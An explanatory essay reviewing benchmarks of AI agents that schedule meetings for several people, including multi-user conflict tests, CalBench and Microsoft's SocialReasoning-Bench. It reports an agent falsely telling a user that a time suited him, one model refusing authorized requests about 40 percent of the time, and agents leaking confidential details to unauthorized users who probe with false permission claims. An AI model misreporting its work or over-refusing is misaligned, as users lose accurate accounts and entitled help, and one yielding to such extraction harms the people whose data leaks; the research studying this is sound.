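The test counts a decision as correct if it matches what one person would have chosen. If Ana has to choose between a meeting with Ben and one with Chloe, the agent gets full marks for predicting her choice, regardless of how far Chloe has traveled. The agent also can't suggest another time for the meeting it declines. Improving an agent's score would make it more faithful to its principal, but no better at weighing what the others lose.

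### One agent and several people

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on 216 scenarios in which a single agent had to arrange a meeting among several users, some required and some optional. Another language model simulated the users. In half of the scenarios the users stated their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent had to ask for some of it. The agent's instructions were to look for a time that worked for everyone and to favor preferred times over second choices.

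The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, meaning that the final time met every required person's constraints. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 73 percent, and most of the recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 60 and 70 percent. GLM-5.3's success rate was 85 percent when users volunteered all their times and 75 percent when they had to be asked. As groups grew from two people toward 20, success rates fell and conversations took longer.

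In one failure, an older model, Llama 3 70B, suggested Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert, whose attendance was required, answered that he could do only 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance. Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. Eleven o'clock would have suited both, and the agent could have asked the other four about it. Instead, it thanked Oliver for his flexibility, assured Rupert that it had found a time that worked for him, and booked 10:30.

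To find out why the task was hard, Yang and colleagues reran it with four of the models. They kept the participants and their constraints the same but had one organizer use the participants' calendars to answer every question. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. When all the information was available from the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63 to 94 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 66 to 90 percent.

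The single-organizer version is closer to the calendar task in NATURAL PLAN, a 2024 benchmark from Google DeepMind in which a model had to find a meeting time from schedules written as text. Good models can now usually do this. Keeping track of what each of several people has said, and noticing who hasn't answered, is much harder for them.

The result also suggests that assistants built around the organizer have a technical advantage besides the commercial ones, since an agent that listens to one person makes fewer mistakes. But the organizer in this experiment could answer from everybody's calendar, and Ana can't. If Ana had to guess when Ben was free, the agent would be just as consistent but wrong more often.

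The exact percentages depend on the simulated users. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to simulate them, the success rates of three agents fell by between 3 and 28 points, partly because the users negotiated less reliably. Real invitees may be easier or harder to deal with than either set of simulated users.

### Conflicting orders and confidential details

The study includes two other tests that an agent for several people would have to pass. In the first, users with different ranks give instructions that may conflict, and the agent has to choose which to follow and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive might tell the agent to stop a project while an engineer asks it to continue. In the second, the agent holds protected information, such as salaries, that it must give only to authorized users. Some unauthorized users try to trick it with false claims of permission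 or appeals to urgency.

| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Kept information from unauthorized users | Gave it to authorized users | Arranged a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
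| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

All scores are out of 100, but the score for choosing instructions gives partial credit and penalizes both accepting a wrong instruction and refusing a right one, while a meeting either succeeds or fails. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure exactly how much harder it is to arrange a meeting. The results do show that the abilities are separate, since Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the 26 models at choosing among conflicting instructions but failed in more than a third of its attempts to arrange a meeting.

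The tests also use different rules for settling disagreements. For the conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues ranked the users and told the agent to follow the higher-ranked one. For the protected information, they supplied a list of authorized users. In the meeting task, everybody counted equally and the required attendees had to be able to come. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were co-equal principals, they would need an agent that could weigh their wishes equally, as in the meeting task, and it could not use rank to decide which of those wishes to give up.

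An agent may take rank into account even when it should not. In a variation on the first test, the researchers sometimes gave the highest authority to an intern and told the agent to ignore job titles. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost 7 points. If a scheduler has the same tendency, it could favor the user with the most senior title in a group that has agreed to decide as equals.

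Confidentiality matters in scheduling because a shared agent learns why people are busy. Claude Sonnet 5 protected information almost perfectly in the first round of conversation, scoring 99.7, but its score fell to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely leaked information but failed to give authorized users what they asked for about 40 percent of the time. A scheduler that cautious might not tell Ana that Ben was free on Tuesday, even with Ben's permission.

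Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more when other users were in the conversation, while GPT-5.2 leaked less. GPT-5.2 gave away protected details in 32 percent of runs when it was alone with the attacker, and in none when others were present. A developer who tested either model with one user at a time would get the wrong idea of how it behaves in a group.

Yang and colleagues tried to help the models handle conflicting instructions by giving them a verified list of users and ranks and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's score rose by about 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 6, while the changes for the other two models were too small to be sure of. Yang and colleagues recommend checks outside the model and a structured record of what each user has said. A check like the ones in Sze and Zhang's scheduler would have stopped the 10:30 meeting if the software had recorded Rupert's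 two possible times as a constraint.

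## Experiments in which each person has an agent, 2025 to 2026

An agent that serves only one person avoids the conflicting instructions that Yang and colleagues' models struggled with. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one, their agents have to negotiate, as the research schedulers of the 1990s did, but language models can do this in free text. Ben's agent can explain that Tuesday is possible but awkward, and it can also accidentally reveal the reason.

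All the experiments below are simulations with invented calendars, and nobody has to attend the meetings.

### Organizers with orders to please everyone

In *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), ten agents had to schedule 15 meetings, each with up to four attendees, in a ten-hour day. Each meeting had an organizer, and only the organizer's agent could set its time. Each agent had access only to its own user's preferred hours, so the agents first exchanged this information on shared message boards, and then the organizers' agents booked the meetings.

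An owner's agent was instructed to maximize everyone's satisfaction, though it could have chosen its own user's favorite hour. A meeting earned a point for each attendee who preferred the chosen hour, and more points for attendees who could get there, given their other meetings and the walk between buildings. On a scale from 0 for the worst schedule to 100 for the best, agents running on GPT-4.1 averaged 83 and those on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 82. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 73, but it often failed to schedule all its meetings, and the average excludes those runs.

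So even fairly old models could use an organizer's control to benefit a group when told to. The scores are totals, though, so they would hardly reveal whether owners got their favorite hours slightly more often than everyone else. When one agent tried to mislead the others, GPT-4.1 mini's average fell by only 0.1, but a lie that got one user a better hour and someone else a worse one could leave the total unchanged.

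### Five calendars and five meetings

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, removed the organizer's control. (The lead author is not the Zou of the Doodle study.) Five agents each had a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrived one after another, each for three of the agents in rotation, so every agent had three to attend.

The calendars were already mostly full. A few entries were immovable, and each of the others had a *displacement cost*, a number for how much moving it would inconvenience the person. In 45 of the 90 tasks, every displacement cost was 1. In the other 45, the displacement cost of an errand was 1, 2 or 3. The agents received these values as 1, 10 and 100, because in pilot runs the models had treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same.

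For each meeting, the agents first exchanged messages. An agent outside the meeting could join in if it received a message, since moving an earlier meeting was sometimes less disruptive than moving an errand. Then each of the three participants' agents separately wrote the new meeting into its own calendar. The meeting counted only if all three had chosen the same slot and every earlier meeting still matched on everyone's calendar. If Chloe's agent agreed to Tuesday and then wrote down Wednesday, the meeting failed for all three.

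The researchers built each task around a hidden solution, so all five meetings could always be scheduled. For comparison, a conventional solver with access to every calendar found the best schedule.

The agents were scored by comparing their choice with the solver's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can meet on Tuesday or Wednesday. Meeting on Tuesday would make Ben move an event, with a penalty of 3, while meeting on Wednesday would make Ana move one, with a penalty of 1. The solver picks Wednesday because the penalty is lower, but the agents settle on Tuesday.

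An agent's success is the share of its meetings that it places, so all three agents succeed here. *Excess displacement cost* is an agent's displacement cost beyond what it would have in the solver's schedule. It is 3 for Ben's agent and zero for the other two.

To measure fairness, the researchers count gains as well as losses. Compared with the solver's schedule, Ben is worse off by 3, Ana is better off by 1 and Chloe is no different, so the average loss is 2/3 per person. An agent's fairness score is the distance between its user's result and that average, which gives 2 1/3 for Ben's agent, 1 2/3 for Ana's and 2/3 for Chloe's. Lower scores are fairer, so an agent also scores badly if its user does much better than average.

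This definition measures fairness against the least disruptive schedule, which may itself be unfair. If Ben's errands were always the least disruptive to move, a schedule that moved them every time would get a perfect score, even though Ben might reasonably consider it unfair.

### What the agents achieved

Four of the models took part in every game, and Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek each took the fifth seat in a third of them. In the table, the first number in each cell is for tasks with equal costs and the second for tasks with varied costs. Lower is better in every column except the first. (The last column is explained further on.)

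| Model | Meetings placed | Excess cost | Unfairness | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93% / 79% | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.66 | 10.5 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% / 84% | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.96 | 19.2 / 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% / 79% | 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 8.9 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% / 82% | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 8.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% / 84% | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 13.7 / 12.9 |
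| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83% / 77% | 0.40 / 1.49 | 0.54 / 1.38 | 5.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% / 77% | 0.44 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 5.3 / 3.5 |

A model's success rate depends partly on the other two agents, because one agent's mistake makes the meeting fail for all three. The excess costs cover only the meetings that the agents placed, so Llama's low figure of 0.24 leaves out nearly a quarter of its meetings, and those may have been the ones with higher costs.

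Among agents that placed all three of their meetings, 26 percent still had higher costs than they would have had in the solver's schedule. Sending more messages did not reliably lower costs. In the tasks with varied costs, GPT-5.4 Mini sent slightly more messages per meeting than DeepSeek but had about four times the excess cost.

### When an agent keeps its user's costs to itself

GPT-5.4 Mini's results changed most between the two kinds of task. They were unremarkable when costs were equal. When costs varied, the model had by far the highest excess cost and the worst fairness score, though it revealed little about its user's calendar.

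Zou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots and reported its user's availability about as often as the other models, or more often. But it mentioned its user's costs or constraints in only 6.3 percent of cases, compared with 29.2 percent for the others.

In the small example above, this would be Ben's agent replying that Tuesday and Wednesday both work, which is true but reveals nothing about what Ben has on Tuesday. If Ana's agent then says Wednesday would be difficult for her, Tuesday looks like the considerate choice, and Ben ends up rescheduling the commitment that is hardest of all to move.

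This may have been encouraged by the agents' instructions, which forbade them to share their cost functions but let them describe a move in words, as easy or difficult. So Ben's agent could have written, without breaking a rule, that Tuesday would be hard for him.

The evidence that silence caused the unfairness is only suggestive. The search relied on word patterns that missed over a third of the relevant statements in a hand-checked sample, though the gap between the models is large. Llama also fits this explanation poorly, since it leaked even less than GPT-5.4 Mini but had the best fairness score. Zou and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from withholding the wrong kind of information, not from privacy itself. A direct test would tell the same model to mention difficulty in some runs and hide it in others, then compare the burdens.

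### The same tasks without conversation

Zou and colleagues also ran the tasks with programs that exchange fixed messages, much like the early research schedulers. In IMAP, one participant's program requests the others' costs for every slot, adds them up and picks the slot with the lowest total. SD-MAP proposes one slot at a time and receives only a yes or no. DSM requests scores for a batch of slots, and the researchers ran it once with settings that favored the group's benefit and once with settings that favored privacy. In each pair of numbers, the first is again for equal costs.

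| Protocol | What participants reveal | Meetings placed | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% / 100% | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| DSM, for the group | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 100% / 99% | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to each proposed slot | 62% / 63% | 1.68 / 3.64 |
| DSM, for privacy | Scores for up to two slots at a time | 46% / 49% | 0.98 / 2.08 |

IMAP placed more meetings than any language model. With varied costs, only Llama had a lower excess cost than IMAP, and it placed far fewer meetings. IMAP has some excess cost because it handles one meeting at a time, whereas the solver is given all five at the start. This presumably explains some of the models' excess cost too.

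The models did much better than SD-MAP, which relies on yes-or-no answers about whether a person can make a given time, much like a ballot email. A yes from Ben could mean that the slot is empty or that he could clear it only with great trouble, so the program can't avoid the slots that are hard for him. The models could at least indicate that a time was awkward, and most of them did.

IMAP does well, but it requires every participant to hand over a complete list of costs for every meeting, a drawback that the table doesn't show. The program also treats these lists as accurate, so if Ben's agent claimed that each of his errands cost 3, IMAP would steer meetings away from them. Ephrati and Rosenschein tried to solve this problem in 1991 with a charge. CalBench assumes that agents report truthfully, so it doesn't test how exaggeration would affect either the programs or the models.

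### How much the agents gave away

The privacy column measures how much the other agents learned about a user's calendar. An observer starts by assuming that each of Ben's slots is equally likely to be busy or free. After every round, the researchers asked each agent to rate, from −3 to 3, how its beliefs about every other agent's slots had changed. A full-strength change toward the truth counts as one slot of lost privacy, and a change in the wrong direction counts as zero. The researchers then subtracted five slots per game to allow for what an agent must reveal to schedule anything. DeepSeek's score of 19.18 with equal costs means the other agents learned the equivalent of about 19 slots beyond that allowance, added up over the game.

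This measure of leakage is rough. Only 53 percent of the changes that agents reported went toward the truth, which is little better than chance. Agents faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so some of the measured leakage may be lucky guessing. However, another model that read the same messages afterwards found about two and a half times as much leakage as the agents had reported, and Zou and colleagues treat their own figure as a lower bound. The gap between DeepSeek and Llama is probably real, but the measure is too rough to rank the models between them reliably.

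The agent that opened a discussion revealed about a quarter more information than the others, because it had to name times before it knew anything about theirs. It did not benefit from revealing more, as its excess cost was about the same as that of the others.

Each calendar entry also had a private description, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. In the main runs, the researchers found no message that revealed a description. In an earlier set of 504 games, some of which included an agent that probed for secrets, a keyword search found 35 such messages among nearly 37,000.

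Agents far more often passed on what another agent had said. In those earlier games, 6,971 messages seemed to mention a third agent's availability, and 1,757 seemed to mention its costs or errands. These counts are probably too high, because the search could not separate gossip from harmless coordination. Still, they suggest that even a careful agent cannot fully protect what it shares. If Ben's agent tells Ana's in confidence that Tuesday is difficult, it cannot control what Ana's agent then writes to Chloe's.

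Nakamura and colleagues tested this weakness directly with GPT-4.1 mini. One agent received personal information from another, along with an instruction not to reveal private information about any other agent. When a third agent tried to extract the information, the first agent disclosed it accurately every time. GPT-4.1 mini is older and smaller than most of the models in CalBench, and it also faced deliberate questioning, which the agents in CalBench's main runs did not.

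### An agent for the invitee

CalBench's agents mostly shared an aim, since all of them had to schedule the meetings. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of tests from May 2026, gives the two sides opposite aims. In its calendar test, the agent being tested serves the invitee, whereas the schedulers of the 2010s served the organizer.

Suppose Ana wants to meet Ben, and their agents negotiate the time. Ben's agent has his calendar for the day and a score between 0 and 1 for every slot. Ana's agent has the reverse of his scores, so his best slot is her worst. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and Ben's scores for them differ. Ana's agent always opens by asking for a time when Ben is busy. The agents then have at most ten rounds to agree.

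Microsoft calls its main measure *outcome optimality*. It is the share of the available value that an agent wins for its principal, counting only slots that both people can make:

(value of the chosen slot − value of the worst slot) ÷ (value of the best slot − value of the worst slot).

In the opening example, among the half-days when Ben and Ana are both free, Ben rates Monday morning lowest, at 2, and Wednesday morning highest, at 9. If they settle on Tuesday afternoon, which he rates 7, his agent scores (7 − 2)/(9 − 2), or about 0.71. The agent would score 0 for Monday morning and 1 for Wednesday morning.

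This score measures loyalty rather than fairness. Since the preferences in the test are opposed, an agent gets full marks only when the other person gets her worst possible time. The formula also exaggerates small differences. If Ben rated the same slots 7, 8 and 9, his agent would still score 0 for the first, even though he would be happy with it.

Microsoft's test also doesn't measure whether agents avoid times that both people dislike, because every slot that is bad for one side is good for the other. Ana and Ben are both free on Wednesday afternoon, but she gives it a 2 and he gives it a 4, so a good pair of agents would avoid it without any argument.

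The second measure, *due diligence*, is meant to separate skill from luck. At each step, Microsoft compares the agent's action with what a simple program would have done, and the score is the share of steps where the two match. The program looks up the relevant information before answering, opens with its principal's best time, and settles for a worse time only after the better ones have failed. An agent that accepted a convenient offer without looking at the calendar would score well on outcome but badly on diligence.

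### Booked, but at whose preferred time?

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the invitee's agent. The organizer's agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The invitee's agents booked nearly every meeting, but Microsoft reports that the times tended to be closer to the organizer's ideal than to the invitee's, and that the invitee's average outcome was below the midpoint.

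In one example, GPT-4.1 first proposed its user's favorite slot but gave it up early. In another, it accepted the first request without checking the calendar and double-booked its user. Microsoft also added a few lines of instructions telling the agents to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for their user. This raised GPT-5.4's average score by 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale but had little effect on GPT-4.1.

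It is not clear which part of the advice helped. Other researchers could find out, because Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, the manual for the test software, offers separate instructions for gathering information, persisting on the user's behalf and maximizing the outcome.

Microsoft also presents the results in a way that is hard to reconcile with the claim about averages. It calls a result "robust" if the agent scored at least 0.5 on both outcome and diligence. Every model did so in more than half of the calendar tasks, GPT-4.1 in 63 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 90 percent.

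If 90 percent of Gemini's outcomes were 0.5 or better, its average can't have been lower than 0.45. The average could fall below the midpoint only if almost all of those outcomes were at or barely above 0.5 and the other 10 percent were near zero. That is possible, since the middle of three evenly spaced slots is worth exactly 0.5, but it would be strange. The averages may pool all four models, or the two sets of figures may come from different instructions. Microsoft's post doesn't explain the difference, so the claim that agents favor the organizer is weaker than its headline findings suggest.

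The results were worse when the organizer's agent was hostile. Microsoft had some of these agents apply pressure, try to extract private details or use odd, invented tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes refused to deal with them, but the other models rarely did and got substantially worse outcomes. The same models refused more often when haggling over a price. Microsoft suspects that bad intentions are harder to spot in a social request. This seems plausible, since pushy emails about meetings are fairly common.

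### Is this the organizer's old advantage?

The email assistants favored the organizer partly because the invitee had no assistant. Here Ben has an agent with a score for every slot. If the meeting still ends up at Ana's preferred time, it is most likely because his agent gives in too easily.

But Ana also asked for the meeting, and her agent always makes the first proposal. Ben's agent could be too accommodating in general, defer to whoever requested the meeting, or favor the first time anyone mentions. Microsoft's design can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require letting the invitee's agent open in half the runs and changing nothing else. The manual lists settings for the model on each side, but none for which agent writes first.

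Making the first proposal is less of an advantage here than it was in a ballot email, where the invitee could settle the matter by accepting one of the organizer's times. Ana's agent opens with a time Ben can't make, so Ben's agent, if competent, has to decline it and can propose Ben's favorite time instead. CalBench also provides no evidence that speaking first helps, although its agents did not have opposing aims.

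Microsoft's most evenly matched runs used Gemini 3 Flash on both sides. The invitee's agent got at least half of the available value in 90 percent of those tasks, if that figure is right. If organizers had a strong built-in advantage, the organizer's agent should have done better. However, the match wasn't quite even, because Microsoft let the invitee's agent reason for longer.

Several of the same researchers returned to the calendar task in August in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They used an adapted version in which failing to agree scores zero, and this time every GPT model they tested averaged above the midpoint.

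| Invitee's agent | Average outcome |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on scheduling only | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on six bargaining tasks | 0.74 |

The May and August versions must differ in important ways, so the August results are not simply a correction of the May ones. In the price negotiations that accompanied the calendar test, GPT-4.1 won almost nothing for its user in May and 0.80 in August, and an old model can't have improved that much in three months. The August figures show that an invitee's agent can do reasonably well for its user under some conditions, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the encounter.

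Hua and colleagues argue that assistants are poor at representing someone because companies train them to be open and agreeable, which also makes them pleasant to use. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, by rewarding it only for the value of the slot it finally obtained. Its average rose from 0.30 to 0.54. When they trained it on scheduling and then on five other bargaining tasks, such as dividing camping supplies and negotiating a job offer, its average reached 0.74.

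In all these runs, the model was the invitee's agent, answering someone else's request, so a large part of its poor performance before training must have come from its behavior rather than its position. The side making the request may still have a separate advantage, which these experiments did not measure.

Training on scheduling alone made the model worse at haggling over secondhand goods and at negotiating a job contract, so it had not learned a general skill in standing up for a user.

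### If every agent is loyal

In Microsoft's test, a better outcome for Ben always means a worse one for Ana. Assuming their scores are exact mirror images, if both use an agent that typically wins 0.74 of the available value, at least one agent must win less than that. The agents could also hold out for all ten rounds and book nothing, which is worse for both people than any slot the agents turned down.

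People rarely want an agent to bargain that hard over a meeting. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing a senior executive toward an inconvenient time could damage a valuable relationship, and that compromise is sometimes the right result. Its test treats every meeting as a single encounter between strangers, so an agent loses nothing by being difficult. Ben might prefer the agent that scored 0.5 because he has to work with Ana next month.

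CalBench has the opposite limitation. It rewards agents for keeping everyone's burden low, but doesn't measure whether an agent served its own user well when the least burdensome schedule for the group was bad for that user. Ben's agent would do well there if it offered to move his errand whenever that was the least burdensome change. If it did this every week, it would help the other agents but might not represent Ben well.
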